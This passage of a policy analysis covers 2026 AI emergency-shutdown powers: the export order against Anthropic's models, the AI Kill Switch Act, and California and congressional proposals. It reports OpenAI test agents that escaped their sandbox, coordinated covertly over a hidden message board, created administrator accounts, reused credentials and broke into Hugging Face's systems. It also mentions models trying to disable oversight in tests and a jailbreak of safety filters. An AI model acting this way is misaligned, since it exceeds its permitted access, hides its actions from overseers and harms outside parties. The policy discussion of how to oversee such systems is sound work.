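Sacks says the administration asked for a repair and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court". If his account is right, officials tried a milder step before the harshest one. Anthropic's source says the company received an unexplained demand to withdraw both models, which would have left it with little idea of what to repair.

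The choice of law also mattered because export controls govern who may receive a technology. Commerce can use them to block a country's access, but it could require a filter repair only by making the repair a condition of a licence. Even so, it could have exempted Mythos, since Anthropic had already vetted the partners who used it and the jailbreak concerned filters on the public version.

Japan Today quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that a functioning administration would have asked for more testing or safeguards before the release. The government did something similar with OpenAI that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A limit at launch does less damage because nobody depends on the model yet.

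### The staged return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, according to IAPP. Talks on Monday 15 June ended with the controls still in place because officials believed users could still disable some of Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED reporting reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. This solved much of the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic could check a list of organisations far more easily than the nationality of each user. Commerce could have included the same exemption for Mythos in its 12 June letter.

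The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

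Commerce also obtained promises that went beyond the fault. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks in the models, to work out procedures for later releases with officials, and to tell them about any malicious activity it found. Ten days before the order, the president had directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Anthropic says its commitments, which include early government access to advanced models, build on earlier cooperation and its own proposals. Still, a company whose main product is offline can hardly refuse. This kind of bargaining would be limited if the conditions for resuming service concerned only the fault.

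### Speed, secrecy and the charge of favouritism

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what facts supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked the developer to pause or make repairs, what would persuade Commerce to rescind the order, and who would decide. Published criteria and a written finding would have answered most of these questions in advance. According to Cyber Security News's summary, Commerce's letter allowed the developer to apply for a licence but provided no appeal and no date for review.

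The lack of criteria made it hard to rule out political motives. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the alarm came from one of Anthropic's investors. The request to OpenAI, though a much milder measure, also suggests that officials were not concerned about only one company.

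Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for acting quickly. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later, because nobody can take the knowledge back. There is also a case for secrecy, since publicly explaining a working bypass would teach attackers how to use it.

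Secrecy protects the technique, but Commerce could have published its criteria without describing the technique. The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but it does not explain why there was no hearing afterwards and no expiry date. Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

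### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd fit for an order against all foreign nationals, and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

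The essay's main objection is that a chat with a model may not be an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which has traditionally meant passing on something like source code. Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. If access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to bar foreigners inside the United States from using the models, which was the part of the order that made partial compliance impossible for Anthropic.

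Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

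The constitutional objections concern free speech and due process. American sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and export rules exempt widely disseminated software. Both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information, and a model's written answers arguably qualify. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's loosely limited power to sanction AI companies puts protected expression at risk. The due process objection is that Anthropic lost the use of its product without a stated reason or a chance to respond. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka predicted that someone would almost certainly challenge the order on this ground.

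Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, and its complaint included the argument about informational materials. MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) that Legion also claimed the order exceeded the statutes behind it. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026), so no court ruled on its arguments. Short emergency orders often escape review because they end before a judge reaches the merits.

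### The separate Pentagon case

Anthropic's own lawsuits concern a separate Pentagon decision, which rests on different statutes and does not affect public access. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, after it had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The designation removed Claude from defence systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

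A federal court in California set aside one designation in August. It found that the law did not cover Anthropic's conduct and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

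The appeals court held that Anthropic's chance to respond after the decision satisfied due process, given the government's need to act quickly. That would weaken an objection that there was no hearing before the June order, but not an objection that there was none afterwards. The statute also required the Pentagon to find that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, a test much like the English rule that an arrest must be necessary. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court accepted a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. Officials could give the same reason for nearly any total ban, so a necessity test in an AI law may not limit them much if judges defer to them this readily.

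### The Atlantic Council's proposals

The Atlantic Council's analysis, written after Fable's return, proposes limits on the power Commerce used. The department would publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would define which abilities trigger a review, what separates a bug that a company can patch from a national-security emergency, how much notice is required, and how to appeal an order or have it narrowed.

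CAISI would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

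These rules would mostly have affected how the June order was issued. Officials would have had to put their reasons in writing and get CAISI to agree with them. The 30-day limit would not have applied, because the controls lasted 18 days. The analysis acknowledges that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, which is a serious weakness in an agency that might have to assess a jailbreak in an afternoon.

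The required finding may also be too demanding. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, so the June order would probably not have met the requirement. But an order against a far worse jailbreak would also fail if attackers had not yet used it. A trigger based on imminent danger, like the one in the Clean Air Act, would let officials act in that case, and the written finding and expiry date would still limit them. Bills in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, have since addressed what should trigger a shutdown.

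## The AI Kill Switch Act and the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

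### Who stopped the agents

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran them without the filters that protect its public products because it wanted to see their full abilities. A research model never intended for release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been working separately, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to Perez, the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

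The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published alongside it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a test run; the on-call team advises that they need not stop it |
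| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and then resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect its agents with Hugging Face |
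| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down, stops all its training and use, and finds and shuts down one more copy |

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. An order that shut down the leading commercial models during an attack could leave many more defenders without their tools.

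OpenAI had the technical ability to stop its tests and did so soon after the alert of 19 July. Its staff could have done the same on 27 June, but they did not recognise how serious the activity was, so a law requiring the company to have an off switch would have made little difference that day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Switching off one model would not have been enough either, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

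### Which companies the bill covers

Lieu's office has posted a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) dated 13 July. The version he introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives ten days later may differ in places, although press reports on it give the same thresholds.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts organisations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

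Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill covers more companies than state laws that apply only to developers of the most advanced models. A software firm with a hugely successful product built on another company's model could also be covered, though an ordinary business that buys a chatbot would not.

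If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it would not cover the newest and least understood systems for months, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. Counting revenue from a company's whole line of models would close this gap, and the sponsors presumably meant that. The Secretary could also settle the point, because the bill tells the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects civilian computer networks, is responsible for these updates.

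### An incident or only a risk

Accounts of the bill differ on what would allow an order. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, includes differing statements from supporters. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation refers to a system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI refers to an order when a serious incident occurs.

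Steinhauser is right about the text. The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The words "credible risk" appear in a different subsection, about the rules that the agency would write for companies. In writing them, the agency must consider requiring companies to be able to respond in stages when there is evidence of a credible risk. That passage does not give the government power to order such a response.

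The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

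Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. The government could issue an order if an agent were caught hiding its actions from a monitor, so it would not always have to wait for a disaster. But it could not act on a dangerous ability until someone had seen a system misuse it. Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problem behind the June export order as well as the Hugging Face intrusion. But the June order was based on a jailbreak that researchers had demonstrated, which would probably not count as a covered incident.

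None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, in order to find its faults. The exclusion lets developers do this without triggering a government order, the risk of which might otherwise tempt them to test less. It also covers some of the evidence that supporters cite. A representative of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues for the bill by citing models that tried to disable their oversight in controlled tests, but the bill would not treat those cases as incidents.

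### Would the bill have applied in July?

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company because of ChatGPT. The research model is a harder case, since no customer had used it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. However, the posted text includes that condition in its definition of a company, and its definition of a system mentions only the cost of computing power. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would probably have met the cost requirement.

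The exclusion for testing would have caused more trouble. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking a test throughout and attacked Hugging Face to pass it. The government could have answered that Hugging Face was not part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

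The government's reading seems better. The exclusion exists because a test does no harm to outsiders, and that reason no longer applies once agents break into another company. Still, nobody should have to argue about this during an emergency. The sponsors could settle the question by ending the exclusion whenever a system acts outside the test environment its developer set up.

A Secretary could probably have made the finding, because OpenAI itself wrote that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and the bill counts an unauthorised change to safety restrictions as an example of lost control. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes a different view from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who said that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If so, its goal was the one that OpenAI intended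 and only its methods were wrong, which would weaken the case for the finding.

Timing would have limited what an order could achieve. Until 20 July neither the government nor Hugging Face knew which company an order should address. By then Hugging Face had already contained the attack, and the bill gives no power over an attack's victim. From 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement, the Secretary could have ordered the company to stop running the research model, preserve its weights and records, and confirm that it had done so. OpenAI took most of these steps itself within about four days.

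An order might have saved a day or two. The audit that the bill requires after every order could have been more useful, because OpenAI overlooked one copy of the model until 29 July, and an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

The Secretary could also have ordered OpenAI to shut down the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, since the same model had taken part. That would have been a poor use of the power, because the danger came largely from how OpenAI had set up its evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these evaluations, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A narrow order could have stopped the evaluations without cutting off any customers.

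The duty to report might have mattered more than the power to give orders. A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to tell the department. For the July intrusion, the deadline would have been 4 August, well after OpenAI's own announcement. But agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, some during training runs, which are not obviously "structured testing". If what the OpenAI team saw in late May counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

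That depends on someone recognising that the event is reportable. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the message board meant, and the staff who investigated on 27 June saw no need to stop the run. A reporting duty would need simple examples that an engineer on a night shift could apply, such as an agent accessing the internet without authorisation.

### A list of measures without an order

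The section the bill would add to the law has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* accordingly describes a response in which officials could limit access or computing power before resorting to a shutdown. The bill's text supports this only in part, because it contains two lists of measures with different legal force.

| Measure | Must companies be able to do it? | Does the order power name it? |
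|---|---|---|
| Stop inference, meaning that the model produces no more output | Yes | Yes |
| End users' access | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Yes | Yes |
| Shut the system down | Yes | Yes |
| Slow the system, or reduce its users or computing power | Only if the agency's rules require it | No |
| Disable or restrict one capability | Only if the agency's rules require it | No |
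| Suspend the system | Only if the agency's rules require it | No |
| Move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version | Only if the agency's rules require it | No |

The agency must consider requiring the measures in the lower half, which include most of the milder steps, but it could decide against them. Lieu's office says the bill would require companies to be able to "throttle" their systems, but the text does not guarantee that. The Secretary could perhaps still order a milder measure, because an order "may include" the four named actions, which leaves room for others. However, a company that had never built a way to switch off one feature might be unable to obey, just as Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June.

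Perez observes that the bill does not set an order for applying its measures, so officials could use a severe one without first trying a milder one. The bill also does not tie particular measures to particular kinds of incident. A company could face anything from a suspended account to a full shutdown, whether its system had hidden one action from a monitor or killed ten people.

The bill ties the measure to the danger in one phrase, which requires the action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That would give a court a standard to apply, which is more than the June export order did. But the phrase doesn't cover the harm that the measure itself might do. The agency would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, but the Secretary would have no explicit duty to consider it before giving an order. The bill also has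 no equivalent of the English requirement that officers consider less intrusive means when making arrests.

A few additions would turn the menu into tiers. Concealment without harm might justify limiting the system's tools and preserving a copy of its records. A full shutdown could be reserved for cases where people had died or the company had lost control and could not regain it. The official could still skip a step if the order explained why the milder measure would fail.

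Both lists omit other places where an agent could be stopped. Perez notes that no measure covers the servers agents run on, the chips or the power supply, which often belong to other companies. In July, the agents also used outside accounts and services. An order addressed only to OpenAI would have left those accounts and services running until their owners acted.

### How an order would end

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users where it can how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. It must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the system's operating records). Perez found no other proposal that requires this. The requirement matters for a graded scheme because investigators cannot tell whether a restriction can safely end if the company has deleted the model or its records.

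The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence must be consulted before an order, but neither can block it. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The agency then has five days to decide, and if it does nothing, the petition counts as refused. Under English detention law, by contrast, a suspect must be released unless someone decides to keep holding them.

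The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days. Homeland Security must report each order to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision or for the report.

An order would have no end date and would not need to be renewed, and the bill sets no conditions for resuming operation. A company that had repaired its system would have to persuade the Secretary to withdraw the order, win in court, or wait. These omissions are surprising because the bill already contains the parts of a fair procedure. Congress could add an expiry date like the one in the Clean Air Act.

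Fines can reach $2 million for each day that a company breaks the general rules and $20 million for each day that it breaks the emergency provisions. The department must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes a fine, so fines would put little pressure on a company in the first hours of an emergency. The Attorney General could sue sooner, even over an imminent violation.

The bill also does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is sensible for a fault found in a routine check, but read literally, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within 30 days.

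### Supporters and critics

Perez lists five endorsements of the bill, all from groups that campaign for safeguards on advanced AI, including ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network. Mark Beall, the network's president, argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to use them for more demanding work and win customers. There is some support for this, as Bhargava says companies are already asking AI suppliers for similar controls in their contracts.

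Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was about whether companies should be able to shut their systems down. The poll does not measure support for the more contentious idea of letting a government order them to do so.

One of Thierer's objections in Reason is that the government would be very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July timeline supports this objection for that kind of attack, because the source was unknown until the damage was over. The objection is weaker for a system that keeps misbehaving in public view.

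He also expects a mandatory standard to become a "false baseline of safety", which companies would meet without trying to exceed. That could happen, especially if the agency's rules amounted to a checklist. But on 27 June OpenAI was free to set its own standard, and its staff let the run continue. American developers could also lose ground to foreign rivals that the law does not cover, although the thresholds would limit this disadvantage to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology. Bhargava also expects opposition over cost, because many existing systems lack these functions and adding them is not simple.

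Thierer's worry about free speech deserves more attention than the sponsors have given it. A government that can switch off an information service can silence it, and Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly for this reason. Under the new bill, companies must be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of law, or a breach of the service's own terms. The bill requires only that companies have this ability, and an order would still require an incident. Even so, officials have no obvious need to identify people who might break a chatbot's terms of service, and the sponsors could delete that provision without weakening the emergency power.

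The posted draft of the bill is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, so the sponsors had already written the main provisions. The incident gave them a reason to introduce the bill that week, but the dates count against Reason's description of it as a possible knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The early drafting may also explain why the exclusion for testing fits the July case so badly.

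Foreign governments have a different concern, because an order to stop a model in the United States would also stop it for customers abroad. The day before the bill's introduction, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asking American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill does not require officials to consult other governments or weigh the effect on users abroad.

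### The bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to its Homeland Security Committee, where it remained on 26 November. Moran was the bill's only cosponsor in early October. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

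If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form the party's work on AI would take. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees openings for bipartisan bills, including mandatory kill switches, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president can veto them.

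## Proposals to halt AI models before a court rules: California, Congress and the United Kingdom

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security stop an AI system before a judge reviews the case. Other proposals from 2026 take the same approach. A California report published in November proposes letting state officials halt a model first and defend the order in court afterwards. An amendment to a British cyber security bill would let a minister shut down whole data centres on similar terms. At least one of three further bills in Congress includes emergency orders. Anthropic, which withdrew two models in June because of such an order, has drafted a bill that would require the government to ask a judge first.

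### California's path to a shutdown power

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to the largest AI developers. As Perez notes, it defined a "full shutdown" and would have required developers to be able to carry one out. No official could have ordered a shutdown, so the state would have had to go to court to halt a model. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from January 2026 and given the state's attorney general access to the unredacted results.

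Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*). The same day, he announced that three academics would help the state develop guardrails (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their group published its report in June 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented the next bill, Senate Bill 53, as a response to the report's recommendations.

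Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. Unlike its predecessor, a mid-2025 version of the bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, though they would have had to disclose information about that ability, according to an Assembly analysis. Legislators later dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns.

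After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, Newsom asked state agencies on 18 September 2026 how California could require a kill switch, a measure he had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also points to a gap in Senate Bill 53, which requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported.

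### The emergency order in the California report

The state's Government Operations Agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

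UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the emergency power, which would let officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The developer could challenge the order and ask a court for a temporary injunction, which would let the model run again while the case continued. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

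State law defines catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the report uses "catastrophic" in that sense, the jailbreak behind the June export order would probably not have justified a halt, because the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. The July intrusion at Hugging Face also caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but it would have been much more likely to meet the second part of the trigger, because hundreds of agents were acting against their developer's intentions.

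The "least restrictive" rule is stricter than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires only a proportionate action. It resembles the English instruction to consider less intrusive means before making an arrest, except that California's officials would apparently have to use the milder measure, not merely consider it. It is doubtful that they could. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. A company can meet that requirement with a single switch, in which case a full shutdown may be the least restrictive measure available, as it was for Anthropic in June.

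CalMatters adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. If the legislature makes refusal a condition, officials will have to ask a company to act before ordering it to, which gives the company a chance to stop the danger in its own way. A written request would also settle disputes like the one that followed the June order, when the White House and Anthropic disagreed about what officials had asked for. But a company can stall without refusing. OpenAI's on-call staff did not refuse anything on 27 June, when they advised that the test run could continue. A short deadline, after which silence counts as refusal, would mostly solve this problem.

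The rule for ending an order favours the company more than most powers now in force do. An order must end once the danger has passed, which a company can show either by repairing a fault or by proving that officials were mistaken. But the officials who issued the order would presumably also decide whether the danger had passed, and UA.News mentions no deadline for them to review it.

### Where the evidence would come from

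Much of the California report concerns how officials would get the compelling evidence they must show before acting. Licensed independent organisations would test models throughout development and deployment and pass unredacted findings to state regulators. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the present 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.

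The testers' independence is a weak point. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. That would matter a good deal for emergency orders, because an auditor who fears losing a client may write a cautious report that is unlikely to contain compelling evidence.

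The report covers only catastrophic risk, so the power would not apply to a hiring tool that penalizes women or an image generator that makes fake nude images of real people, however many people they harmed. This limit is sensible for an order that takes effect before a hearing, but California would have to address other AI harms through slower laws.

None of this is binding yet. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom urged Congress and the president to adopt the framework too, or at least to treat it as a minimum standard. Anthropic welcomed the report's approach to independent evaluation in a statement from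 Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead the state's 2025 expert group.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
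|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Standard for release | Government safety standards, with power to block an unacceptably dangerous model | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

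Blocking a model's release and halting a model already in use are different powers, although discussion of the bills tends to treat them as one. Blocking a release disappoints customers who were waiting for it, while a halt cuts off people who have built their work around the model, as Legion's lawyers and developers had with Fable 5. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence to halt a model than to block a release, and a bill that grants both powers ought to state the evidence required for each.

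The SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing this. Its sponsors describe a targeted emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The ordinary power to block a release applies to a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, even if the danger is not immediate. The sponsors also promise due process, which in an emergency would normally mean a prompt hearing after the order.

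Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest weakness, given the speed of progress in AI. The delay would also let the Secretary halt models for a year and a half without the standards and embedded evaluators that are supposed to show when a halt is justified. Commerce was in roughly that position on 12 June, though the bill would give it a clearer statute to act under. Congress could narrow the gap by bringing the evaluators in first, since they need access to the companies more than they need finished standards.

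MONITOR relies on licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, for instance when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If a licence sets terms on how a company may offer a model, a regulator can tighten those terms later, as California's vehicle permits allowed with Waymo. A licence that only approved or rejected a model at launch would help much less, because an official who later wanted to restrict the model would have no list of approved uses to cut.

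The revised FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model but sets no federal standard that models must meet. This makes the bill easier for companies to accept, but it would make each decision to block harder to defend, because the regulator could not cite a standard the model had failed to meet. The original version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revision would keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

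None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so if one of them passed, a company could face emergency orders from both the federal government and California. If the two disagreed about when to lift a restriction, the company would have to obey whichever order lasted longer. Cruise's two licensing agencies took similarly conflicting positions in 2023.

Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, even with Democrats holding at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, will join the House and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

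### Anthropic's alternative: a judge first

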